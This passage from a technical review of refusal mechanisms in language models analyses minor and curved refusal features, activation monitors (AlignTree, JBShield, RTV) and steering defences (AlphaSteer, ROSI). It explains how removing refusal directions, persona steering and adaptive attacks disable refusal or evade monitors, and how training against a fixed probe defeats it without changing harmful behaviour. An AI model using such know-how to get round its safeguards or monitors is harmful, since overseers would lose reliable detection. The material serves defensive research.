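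The dominant direction is the top-ranked one at each layer. In later layers it predicted refusal about as accurately as a conventional probe, and removing it at layer 25 stopped the model from refusing at all. In the first ten layers, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change from ordinary fine-tuning. The number of directions needed to account for that change was highest around layer 20.

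The minor directions responded to features that often accompany harmful requests. In one example at layer 14, the dominant direction responded mainly to words about the harmful subject. A minor direction responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional", and tended to weaken the dominant direction at layer 25. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing prompts, and tended to strengthen the dominant direction. When a third minor direction was removed, the model stopped refusing one family of adversarial prompts but still refused other kinds.

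A single dominant direction can therefore control refusal while several others determine when that direction becomes active. But Pan and colleagues found that refusal fell when they suppressed most of the minor directions and left the dominant one alone, even though the component along the dominant direction moved further from its values on harmless prompts. The size of this component alone did not determine whether the model refused, so a defender who checks only that it remains large could wrongly conclude that the safeguard is intact.

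The method finds only what fine-tuning changed. If the model had learned to recognise harm during its original training and fine-tuning did not change that ability, the method would not find the corresponding directions. Some of the minor directions may also be specific to this training set, since Pan and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial patterns of particular attacks.

### Curved features

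Cones and minor directions still consist of straight lines through activation space, whereas a curved feature stores information in an activation's position along a curve. The survey by Lee and colleagues documents an example from outside safety, in which the days of the week lie on a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that vector to Thursday misses Friday and gives a point well outside the circle, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector cannot produce.

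The circle still has some linear structure. A straight line can separate the weekend from the working days, and the vector does turn Monday into Tuesday. Someone who tested only these two cases could mistake the feature for a linear one.

To see what a curved feature would mean for refusal, suppose that harmful prompts are spread evenly around a circle of radius 3, and harmless ones around a circle of radius 1 with the same centre. The model refuses whenever an activation lies more than 2 units from that centre. Both classes average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, but other linear interventions have these effects:

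| Intervention | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Adding any vector of length 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Adding the vector that best stops refusal of harmful prompts | 77% | 65% |
| Removing any one direction in the plane | 54% | 0% |
| Removing both dimensions of the plane | 0% | 0% |

Adding a vector can easily make this model refuse everything but can stop at most 23% of its refusals of harmful prompts. Teo and colleagues' compressed models showed a similar asymmetry. Either a curved feature or a linear feature with a wide margin in favour of refusal could explain this.

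The last row of the table matters most for a defence because removing two dimensions disables the feature completely and is still a linear operation. The curvature therefore protects the model only against attacks that use a single vector.

Some evidence suggests that refusal in real models can be controlled non-linearly. In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) reports that a non-linear intervention strongly changed refusal in two models where its linear counterpart did almost nothing. Standard linear methods also affect both models, so linear and non-linear control can coexist in one model, and finding a non-linear feature does not show that linear steering will fail. A flexible learned intervention may also produce changes that never occur when the model runs normally, so its success is only moderate evidence that the model itself uses a curved feature.

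The failure of one linear method at one place is also weak evidence about other methods or places. Two further studies found such failures in models with a readable harm or refusal direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that when the harm direction was added at layer 10 of a multilingual model, its effect on the probability of a refusal faded before the output. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that a direction estimated from what a layer adds to the residual stream controlled refusal, whereas one estimated from the residual stream itself produced degenerate text at the same strength.

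### What each account predicts for a defence

The findings support three accounts of refusal, and they differ on what happens when a defence guards a single direction.

If refusal has one control and the many directions differ mainly in style, every successful intervention must change the shared component, either directly or through later layers. Guarding that component should then work against all such interventions, provided the defender estimates it from varied prompts and reads it late enough in the network. The large effect of the mixed vector and the dominant direction reported by Pan and colleagues both support this account.

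If refusal depends on several mechanisms, an attacker can disrupt a direction other than the guarded one, and a monitor on the guarded direction would show a normal value while refusal fails. The independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues come close to this case by construction, since removing them barely changes the component along the difference in means. But each was weaker than the difference-in-means direction, so guarding that direction would still force an attacker to find and combine several others.

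*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) provides a more direct test. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant persona nearly eliminated its refusals, although more than half of the resulting replies were incoherent. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.18. Adding the refusal direction back in an earlier layer left the refusal rate at about 3%, and adding it in late layers raised the rate to between 43% and 66%. It should have restored refusal fully if the persona worked purely by weakening one shared refusal signal. Removing the persona component at a suitable late layer returned the refusal rate to its original 97%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar contrast. A defence that restored only the refusal direction would at best have recovered some of the lost refusals.

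With a curved feature, harmful and harmless prompts can have the same component along any fixed direction. In the two-circle example, a harmful prompt at (0, 3) and a harmless one at (0, 1) both have a first entry of zero, so a monitor that reads only that entry cannot tell them apart. A defence that resets the entry to its usual average of zero could remove information the model needs to refuse. A defence would have to guard the whole plane or measure the distance from its centre.

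In ordinary chat models, the evidence fits one strong shared control with several weaker mechanisms around it better than it fits any of the three accounts alone. If so, guarding the main direction would stop the easiest interventions and leave a smaller risk from the weaker mechanisms. The question remains open for the compressed models because Teo and colleagues added or removed only one vector at a time. Several mechanisms, a curved feature or a wide margin could each explain why that failed.

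## Monitors that read activations

An activation monitor reads a model's activations while the model processes a prompt or writes a reply, and raises an alarm when they indicate harm. The operator can then block the request or ask someone to review it. The simplest monitor is a linear probe with a threshold. A probe and a steering vector can depend on the same gap between harmful and harmless activations, so fine-tuning that closes this gap to prevent steering may also stop the probe from detecting harm.

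The first evidence of this conflict comes from the compressed models, on which linear probes for harm were less accurate than on the originals. Teo and colleagues welcome the drop as a sign of better protection against steering, but it also makes harm harder to detect for an operator who relies on a linear monitor.

### What a weaker probe costs

A moderate loss of accuracy can make a monitor miss most harmful prompts, because nearly all prompts in ordinary use are harmless and the operator must keep the false-alarm rate low. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the averages for harmful and harmless prompts lie 4 units apart. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the probe classifies 98% of prompts correctly. With a slightly higher threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, it catches 95% of harmful ones. If fine-tuning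 halves the distance between the averages, accuracy at the new halfway point falls to 84%, and the probe catches only 37% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

How much this trade-off matters depends on who controls the model's computation. Users of a closed model can't steer it, so its developer has little reason to give up monitor accuracy for steering resistance. The developer of an open model loses less by weakening the monitor, because anyone who downloads the model can switch the monitor off. The trade-off is hardest for a company that monitors a private model but also wants the weights to resist steering if someone steals them.

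Steering resistance does not always have this cost. Qwen's FJLT version resisted steering although its probe accuracy fell only slightly.

### Harm that stays readable after training

A clearer counterexample comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers took a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour, and an early Mistral 7B chat model that had never learned to refuse. They then fine-tuned both with harm probes as the only safety signal. At each step the model wrote replies, a probe scored the activation at every token, and training pushed the scores towards the harmless side. If z is the probe's score for a token and positive values mean harm, the loss is

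max(0, 1 + z)

This reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original.

When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful replies. Their activations had crossed the probe's boundary without a matching change in behaviour. Harmful replies became much rarer when the probe was updated after every step. An operator should therefore refit a monitor after each round of fine-tuning, especially if the training used the monitor's own scores.

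The models trained with updated probes also withstood a standard method for removing refusal directions. On StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how far a reply helps with a harmful request, removal raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of the fine-tuned models by only −0.03 to +0.07. Yet new linear probes could still detect harm from these models' activations. For Mistral, the AUC was 0.88 before training, 0.87 after training against a linear probe and 0.85 after training against a set of 16 non-linear ones. For Llama, the figures were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.87.

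The fine-tuned models could resist steering and still be readable by a probe because the removal method targets refusal, whereas the probe detects harm. At most 1% of the models' replies to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. The models often treated a harmful request as harmless, gave useless placeholder text or produced broken sentences, so the method had little refusal to remove. Steering along the harm direction might still work, since harm remained linearly readable. Removing the refusal direction does not test this.

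These AUCs are also modest for a monitor. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor with an AUC of 0.88 catches about 25% of harmful replies at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUC of 0.85 catches about 19%. The same study found a much stronger signal for dishonesty in Qwen3 14B, where the AUC stayed at 0.98 or 0.99 after training.

### The data a curved boundary needs

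If a linear probe loses accuracy, a non-linear monitor may still detect the signal, just as a curved boundary can separate the classes in the toy XOR model. Teo and colleagues used only linear probes, so they did not test this on the compressed models.

In practice, a curved boundary is hard to learn from a limited number of prompts. In one hypothetical model, activations have 4,096 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 around its group's average, and the harmful and harmless averages lie 6 units apart along a single direction. A linear monitor based on the difference between the mean activations of 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts would classify about 96% of new prompts correctly.

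In a second model, the first two entries follow the XOR pattern. Harmful prompts lie around (3, 3) and (−3, −3), and harmless ones around (3, −3) and (−3, 3), so neighbouring groups are again 6 units apart. A simple non-linear monitor takes the dot product of a new activation with each training activation, squares it, and compares the average for harmful examples with the average for harmless ones. With the same 256 prompts, it would be right only about two thirds of the time, because of the noise from the other 4,094 entries. It would need roughly 5,000 prompts per class to reach 96% accuracy.

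Real activations are less evenly scattered, and a better method could need fewer prompts. But the example shows why a non-linear monitor works best with a few well-chosen inputs. An operator who knew which two entries mattered would need only a few dozen prompts.

### AlignTree

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses this approach. It reduces a prompt's activations to a short list of linear and non-linear readings, and a random forest blocks or allows the prompt based on that list. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which classifies the prompt by comparing readings with a series of thresholds.

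The linear readings come from a refusal direction, which the researchers find with the method of Arditi and colleagues. At every layer, they measure the component of the last token's activation along that one direction. The non-linear readings come from support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that look for a boundary with a wide margin between two classes. With the kernel used here, an SVM scores an activation x by its similarity to stored training examples xᵢ:

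similarity = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The similarity falls quickly with distance, at a rate set by γ, so the boundary can curve around separate groups of examples.

Goren and colleagues train one SVM for each combination of layer and token position, using the first three and last five tokens of the prompt. They keep the most accurate ones on a validation set, half as many as the model has layers. For a model with 32 layers, they would train 256 SVMs and keep 16. The forest would then receive 48 numbers per prompt, 16 from the SVMs and 32 from the refusal readings. It has 50 trees, each at most six levels deep. They produce the forest's training data by cross-validation, so that each SVM scores only prompts it was not trained on. Otherwise the forest might learn to rely on memorised answers.

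The threshold for blocking a prompt favours few false alarms. The researchers choose the one with the highest F score:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), with β = 0.2

Here P is precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and R is recall, the share of harmful prompts caught. A monitor with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.80 scores 0.98. If the two values are swapped, it scores 0.81.

AlignTree needs no second language model and no extra run of the main one. An earlier version of the paper, *AlignTree* (2025), reports that training the monitor takes about three minutes for the largest models on a single workstation graphics processor. In use, the monitor can save time because the model doesn't have to reply to blocked prompts. On one set of attacks against Llama 3.1 8B, the total time fell from 275 to 129 seconds. The monitor saves no time on harmless prompts, and the 2026 paper describes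 the added time as "negligible" compared with other defences but "non-negligible" compared with no defence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The researchers tested AlignTree on nine models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Two of their four attack sets, PAIR and AutoDAN, contain disguised harmful requests. The forest's training data included other examples from both sets. The remaining two, MalwareGen and PromptInject, came from a separate testing toolkit and were not in the training data. MalwareGen contains requests for malicious code, and PromptInject contains attempts to override a model's instructions.

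AlignTree was much better at stopping familiar attacks than unfamiliar ones. On PAIR, it cut the attack success rate from 51% to 6% in Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 14% to 9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to 10% in Gemma 3 12B. Averaged over the three Llama and three Gemma models, success fell by three fifths on the two familiar sets, from 15% to 6%, but only by about a quarter on the two unfamiliar sets, from 33% to 25%. The contrast was clearest in Gemma 3 4B, where the success rate fell from 36% to 13% on PAIR but only from 31% to 29% on MalwareGen, and rose from 54% to 55% on PromptInject.

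This pattern suggests that the monitor learned features of particular attacks as well as harm in general. AlignTree was 98.86% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B on its own test set, but that set could not have revealed the problem because it came from the same sources as the training data.

AlignTree had excellent false-positive results on an easy test. In the main comparison, it refused questions from four common-sense and science sets no more often than the undefended models did. Questions about household objects or school science have little in common with harmful requests. A harder test would use harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. AlignTree used a set of this kind, XSTest, to train its forest but not to measure over-refusal.

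The earlier version of the paper also describes an adaptive attack with 39 prompts, none of which succeeded against AlignTree. But the undefended models had complied with only four or five of them, so there was little room for improvement. *AlignTree* describes the attack as aimed at the model's safety training and does not mention any attempt to evade the forest.

### What the non-linear signal adds

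Goren and colleagues trained several reduced versions of the monitor, so readers can separate the contributions of its inputs. Each cell gives the attack success rate (%) on MalwareGen, then on PromptInject.

| Inputs to the forest | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 91 / 50 | 9 / 43 | 24 / 50 |
| One refusal direction | 89 / 52 | 5 / 44 | 21 / 54 |
| Several refusal directions | 29 / 53 | 4 / 32 | 25 / 53 |
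| Non-linear SVMs | 33 / 46 | 2 / 20 | 26 / 37 |
| One refusal direction and linear SVMs | 61 / 43 | 7 / 18 | 8 / 29 |
| One refusal direction and non-linear SVMs (AlignTree) | 4 / 41 | 5 / 18 | 10 / 40 |

The last two rows differ only in the shape of the SVM boundaries. On Qwen's MalwareGen prompts, the attack success rate was 61% with the linear version and 4% with the non-linear one. The two versions were about equal in Llama, and the linear one did better on both sets in Gemma. With about 100 prompts per set, Gemma's 11-point difference on PromptInject could be due to chance, but Qwen's 57-point difference is too large for that. The non-linear version therefore did clearly better in one of six comparisons.

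Even that gain may not mean that Qwen represents harm non-linearly. The version with several refusal directions also reads the activations only linearly, and it lowered the rate to 29%, less than half the rate with linear SVMs. Some of the information that the linear SVMs missed was therefore available linearly. The SVMs may have fitted chance patterns in the training prompts, or the best layers and tokens may have differed between the two versions.

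None of these monitors is linear as a whole. The forest applies thresholds to many readings and combines the results, so its boundary can be stepped even when each reading is linear. The comparison therefore shows what a curved boundary adds at a single layer and token, but not how AlignTree compares with one ordinary linear probe for harm.

A single refusal direction barely helped in Qwen, lowering the MalwareGen rate only from 91% to 89%. The researchers attribute this to weak safety training. A model that rarely refuses harmful prompts has little refusal signal to read, so monitoring refusal alone is least useful for the models that most need monitoring. The SVMs may have done better because they learn from labels for harm.

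### JBShield and its proposed replacement

JBShield, a defence from 2025, uses one linear concept direction for harmful content and another for the disguise that a particular kind of attack adds (Derya and Sunar, 2026, *Revisiting JBShield*). It measures each at the last token of a single layer and combines the two scores. The defender needs about 30 examples of every attack type and has to know which type to look for.

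An adaptive test by Derya and Sunar raised the attack success rate against JBShield from a reported 0% to as much as 53.4% in the main experiments. They then proposed a new defence, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which checks whether a prompt's refusal signal develops normally through the network.

RTV computes the cosine similarity between the activation and a refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B, with a separate direction for each layer. It does this for the last five tokens, so each prompt gets a list f of 15 numbers. From plain harmless and harmful prompts, the researchers calculate the average list μ for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. They then measure how unusual a new prompt is with the Mahalanobis distance:

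d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This distance accounts for which combinations of readings are normal. Suppose two readings both average 0.20 on harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.9. A prompt with readings of 0.25 and 0.25 has a distance of 1.0, because the two usually rise together. A prompt with readings of 0.25 and 0.15 has a distance of 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself. A monitor that checked each layer separately would miss the second prompt.

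RTV calculates a prompt's distance to each class and raises an alarm if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this smaller distance across the calibration prompts, which should give about 5% false alarms. RTV is designed to catch prompts that resemble neither class. A plainly harmful prompt lies close to the harmful average, so it passes the monitor, and refusing it is left to the model.

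On 164 prompts from the adaptive test of JBShield, RTV reached an AUC of 0.99. It detected all of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 81% at a rate of 1%. This test favours RTV because its choice of features drew on an earlier analysis of how these prompts behaved across layers, although its calibration data contained no attack prompts.

RTV's results on nine standard attack types were more mixed. Given 50 prompts of each type, it detected all of them for five types, and 96%, 88%, 72% and 58% for the other four. It averaged 90% over the nine types without having examples of any of the attacks. JBShield, which had examples of each, averaged 95%. RTV did worst on PAIR, whose fluent prompts produce activations close to those of harmless requests. Derya and Sunar suggest combining activation monitors with an analysis of the prompt's meaning to catch such cases.

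They also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. This is good evidence that RTV resists that type of attack. However, all the experiments used one model, and the researchers leave attackers who can alter the model's input embeddings to future work.

False alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a monitor catches every attack at a 5% false-alarm rate, only about 2% of its alarms are for attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate and 81% detection, about 7.5% are. At either setting, an alarm could trigger a second check, but blocking every flagged prompt would mostly affect harmless users. The false-alarm rate could also be higher in practice, because RTV's harmless calibration and test prompts both came from Alpaca. A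 very different harmless prompt, such as a long piece of code, might also look like an outlier.

RTV's decision rule is non-linear, but all 15 of its readings depend on refusal directions. If fine-tuning removed the linear refusal signal, harmful and harmless prompts could have nearly the same readings, and the Mahalanobis distance could not separate them. A non-linear rule helps with the conflict between steering resistance and monitoring only if its inputs still contain information that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

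### Choosing between linear and non-linear monitors

For ordinary chat models, the evidence gives little reason to expect a non-linear classifier at one layer to do much better than a linear one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that, before any probe-guided training, a single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless activations about equally well. AlignTree's linear and non-linear versions also performed similarly in Llama.

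Combining readings from several places looks more promising. RTV can detect an unusual sequence of readings that no single layer would reveal. It detected at least 97% of the attacks from the JBShield test with as few as 20 calibration prompts per class. So few prompts can be enough because the covariance matrix for 15 readings has only 120 distinct entries. The matrix for the raw activations of one token in Llama 3 8B would have more than 8 million, and an estimate from a few hundred prompts would be mostly noise.

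A flexible classifier also can't restore information that is missing from the activations it reads. Saglam and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 96.7% for their neural-network monitor, and say it more than halved harmful responses to adversarial prompts compared with text-based filters such as Llama Guard 3 8B. But the same network wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless adversarial prompts. Reading an earlier layer or the model's reply might reduce such errors more than using a larger network would.

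A developer can check whether a non-linear monitor is worth using by training it and a linear one on the same activations, then comparing how many harmful prompts each catches at the same false-alarm rate. Whole attack types and data sources, including sources of harmless prompts, should be kept out of training and used for testing. If the non-linear monitor does better only on familiar sources, it has mainly fitted its training data, but if it also does better on new ones, it has probably found a pattern that the linear monitor cannot represent. Running this comparison at several layers of the compressed models would show whether harmful prompts escape all monitors or only linear ones.

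## Defences that steer activations towards refusal

A steering defence changes the model's activations, whereas a monitor only raises an alarm. The defence usually adds a refusal vector so that the model also refuses disguised harmful requests. Attackers use the same kind of vector with the opposite sign, so fine-tuning that makes these vectors useless to attackers could also make them useless to defenders.

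### The cost of a fixed push

The simplest defence adds the same vector to every activation, which makes a model refuse far too often. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with seven kinds of adversarial prompt. The share of attacks that the model refused rose from 48% to 100%, but it then answered only 4% of the harmless, dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest. Weaker steering reduces this problem. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) chose the strength that gave the best defence with acceptable side effects, and over-refusal on XSTest still rose by about 10 percentage points.

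Other defences adjust the push to the prompt. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) measures an activation's component along the refusal direction r̂, relative to a neutral average μ, and adds the same amount again if it is positive:

s = max(0, r̂ᵀ(h − μ)) r̂

An activation with a component of 3 gets a push of length 3, and one with a component of −1 gets none. This defence uses the same direction to recognise unsafe prompts and to correct them. That could be a weakness, because some adversarial prompts mainly reduce the refusal component and would get little or no push.

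### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer learns what to look for separately from where to push. At each steered layer, a matrix Δ turns the activation h into its own push s = Δh, and the model continues with

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ sets the strength. Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero for benign prompts and equal to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. They compute r from malicious prompts alone, as the average activation on those the model refused minus the average on those it answered. This makes r a vector for refusal more than for harm.

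The push stays at zero on benign prompts if Δ first projects the activation h onto the null space of the benign activations, which consists of all directions perpendicular to every one of them. This projection reduces a benign activation to zero, so it produces no push.

Suppose activations have three entries, and benign prompts produce (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Only the third axis is perpendicular to both, so the projection P keeps the third entry and sets the other two to zero. If malicious prompts produce (2, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4), and r is (0, 6, 0), the matrix that computes Δh = (0, 1.5h₃, 0) does what is required. With λ = 1, it gives these pushes:

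| Prompt | Activation | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, from the training data | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Malicious, from the training data | (2, 1, 4) | (0, 6, 0) |
| Benign, of a new kind | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1.5, 0) |
| Malicious, of a new kind | (2, 1, −4) | (0, −6, 0) |

The last two rows show the risks. The defence can still push a harmless prompt towards refusal if the prompt is unlike the training data, and it pushes a malicious prompt on the other side of zero away from refusal. The constraint applies only to what triggers the push, so r itself can lie outside the null space, as it does here.

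With real activations, the null space has to be approximate. Sheng and colleagues use 14,000 benign prompts, far more than Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so probably no direction is perpendicular to all of their activations. They put these activations in the columns of a matrix H, compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ, and treat those with the smallest eigenvalues, along which benign activations extend least, as the null space. The paper gives the share of eigenvectors kept as 0.6, presumably meaning 60%, which would leave about 2,460 dimensions for Δ to respond to. Benign prompts therefore still get a small push.

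The researchers fit the rest of Δ to 2,000 malicious prompts by regularised least squares. This has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient training:

Δ = R Hₘᵀ P (P Hₘ Hₘᵀ P + αP)⁺ P

The columns of Hₘ are the malicious activations, every column of R is r, α penalises large weights, and ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which replaces the inverse for matrices that have none. Because all the columns of R are the same, the solution always has the form Δ = r wᵀ, where w is a list of weights. The push is therefore

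s = (wᵀh) r

Δ has 16.8 million entries in Llama, but it amounts to a linear probe w and a vector r. The vector r sets the line along which Δ pushes activations, and w sets the strength and sign of the push. In the example, w is (0, 0, 0.25).

### How well AlphaSteer separates harmful from harmless

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with steering by a fixed amount along the same direction, r. The GSM8K accuracy figures are based on 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

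| Model | Version | Attacks refused (%) | XSTest questions answered (%) | GSM8K correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 48 | 92 | 81 |
| | Fixed push | 100 | 4 | 65 |
| | AlphaSteer | 92 | 91 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsteered | 21 | 97 | 96 |
| | Fixed push | 100 | 72 | 1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unsteered | 25 | 82 | 79 |
| | Fixed push | 99 | 6 | 0 |
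| | AlphaSteer | 98 | 79 | 79 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection with almost no loss of usefulness on harmless prompts. It did worst on prompts written in code or cipher, where Llama refused 63%. None of the seven attacks was designed to evade Δ.

An independent test, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), found larger side effects. For each model, it collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. It then generated 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours keep the structure of the request, including any multiple-choice options, and five reuse its alarming words. *PatchBench* also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The arrows show the change from the unsteered model to the same model with AlphaSteer.

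| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40 → 93 | 99 → 94 | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 73 | 99 → 96 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 → 88 | 97 → 74 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 → 66 | 99 → 95 | −10.2 |

AlphaSteer was still far more selective than a fixed push, which left the models answering only 28 to 67% of the harmless neighbours. But AlphaSteer made Llama refuse about a quarter of these neighbours, although Sheng and colleagues had found almost no extra refusals on XSTest with the same model. The kind of prompt may explain the difference, because most of the neighbours Llama refused had the same structure as a harmful request, while XSTest mainly tests alarming words.

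Such prompts may resemble the "new kind" of benign prompt in the example. If the 14,000 benign training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, Δ could respond to that format, which would also help explain the losses on MMLU. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) partly supports this explanation, reporting that ordinary performance fell slightly when too few benign activations left the null space under-constrained.

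General ability tests can also miss this kind of damage. Canesse and colleagues tested conditional activation steering, which adds a refusal vector only when the prompt matches a stored pattern. In Llama, it lowered MMLU accuracy by just 0.07 points but lowered the share of harmless neighbours answered by 26 points. In the comparison by Sheng and colleagues, the same method failed every mathematics question because it misclassified them as malicious. Results for these defences evidently depend a lot on tuning and on the choice of harmless prompts.

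### What AlphaSteer would lose without a safety direction

AlphaSteer works only if a weighted sum of activation values can distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones and adding r to the activations causes refusal. These are two of the claims that "linear" can refer to. AlphaSteer does not need one direction to account for all refusal.

In the toy XOR model, the reading part fails completely. For AlphaSteer to work, wᵀh would have to equal 1 for both harmful activations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but wᵀh changes sign when h does. The best compromise is w = 0, so AlphaSteer never steers any activation. The same happens in any model whose harmful and harmless prompts have the same average activation, provided the null space is exact. The formula for w depends on the harmful average after projection, which is zero because the projection sends the identical harmless average to zero.

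Such a failure would at least add no harm, since the model would behave as if it had no steering defence. The compressed models of Teo and colleagues are a less extreme case. Linear probes for harm became less accurate on them, so w would probably miss more malicious prompts or respond to more harmless ones. The push towards refusal might still work, because steering could make these models refuse harmless requests. These predictions are inferences, since Sheng and colleagues tested only ordinary chat models.

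If only the reading part fails, a non-linear monitor could replace w and control the same push. Sheng and colleagues mention an MLP as a possible replacement for their linear matrix but did not try one.

### Rank-One Safety Injection

AlphaSteer has to run alongside the model, so anyone who downloads open weights can leave it out. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, build the push into the weights instead. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), takes a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and scales it to length one, giving ŝ. It then edits every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

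W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input x, the edited matrix produces Wx + α(w̄ᵀx)ŝ, where w̄ᵀx is the average of the entries in the original output Wx. If that output is (1, 5), the edit adds 3αŝ, and if it is (1, −3), the edit adds −αŝ.

This is an odd way to set the strength, because the average entry has no obvious connection with harm and can be negative. The researchers reason that the edit gives a consistent push for an average input. ROSI therefore has no detector like AlphaSteer's w. It probably works selectively because harmful prompts are already closer to triggering a refusal, so a small push affects them more often.

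The gains were largest in models that were initially less safe. The share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi 6B and from 79.5% to 92.7% in Llama 3.2 1B. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points in all nine aligned models.

The edit increased over-refusal more in small models. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 98.6% of harmless requests before the edit and 91.4% afterwards, and its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 4.4 points. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, so over-refusal could increase more on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

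ROSI also offers no protection against someone who removes ŝ. Removal deletes everything a matrix writes along that direction, including the injected part:

(I − ŝŝᵀ)(W + αŝw̄ᵀ) = (I − ŝŝᵀ)W

ROSI strengthens refusal along a direction in the model's activations, which can help against adversarial prompts, but an attacker with the weights can remove that direction. Removing it from the edited matrix gives the same result as removing it from the original matrix.

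### Injecting the wrong direction

ROSI needs a direction that causes refusal, and the difference in means must find it. The closest thing to a test on models without such a direction uses the Dolphin series, which its developers fine-tuned to ignore safety rules. These models rarely refuse, so Abu Shairah and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful requests while they computed ŝ, then removed it for testing. They also repeated the procedure without the instruction. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests.

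| Dolphin model based on | Original | ŝ computed with the instruction | ŝ computed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

Without the instruction, ROSI made three of the four models less safe, so a defence built on the wrong vector can be worse than no defence. But the models responded to a vector from a better procedure, so a suitable direction existed even where the ordinary difference in means did not produce it. Training can also create such a direction. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that its training produced a linear refusal direction, which also induced refusal in the original model.

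The Dolphin results are less clear on adversarial prompts. Either edit lowered the attack success rate for the Qwen-based version, even though the edit without the instruction made it less safe on plain harmful requests. After the edit with the instruction, the version based on Llama 3.1 8B gave only safe responses to plain harmful requests, but 82% of attacks from one collection still succeeded.

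The comparison with Teo and colleagues' models is also imperfect because those models, unlike the Dolphin models, refuse reliably. ROSI would probably make the compressed models refuse more, since adding a difference-in-means vector did, but most of the extra refusals would be on harmless prompts. Nobody appears to have tried ROSI on the compressed models.

When a feature is curved, even steering intended to increase refusal can reduce safety. In the two-circle model, adding a vector of length 1.5 moves some harmful activations inside the refusal boundary and some harmless ones outside it. The model, which made no mistakes before steering, would then answer 20% of harmful prompts and refuse 42% of harmless ones.

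### Safety side effects of other steering vectors

Developers also steer models for purposes unrelated to safety, and this can accidentally weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 7B towards general compliance lowered its refusal rate on plainly harmful prompts from 85% to 53%. Steering it towards replies in JSON lowered the rate to 70%.

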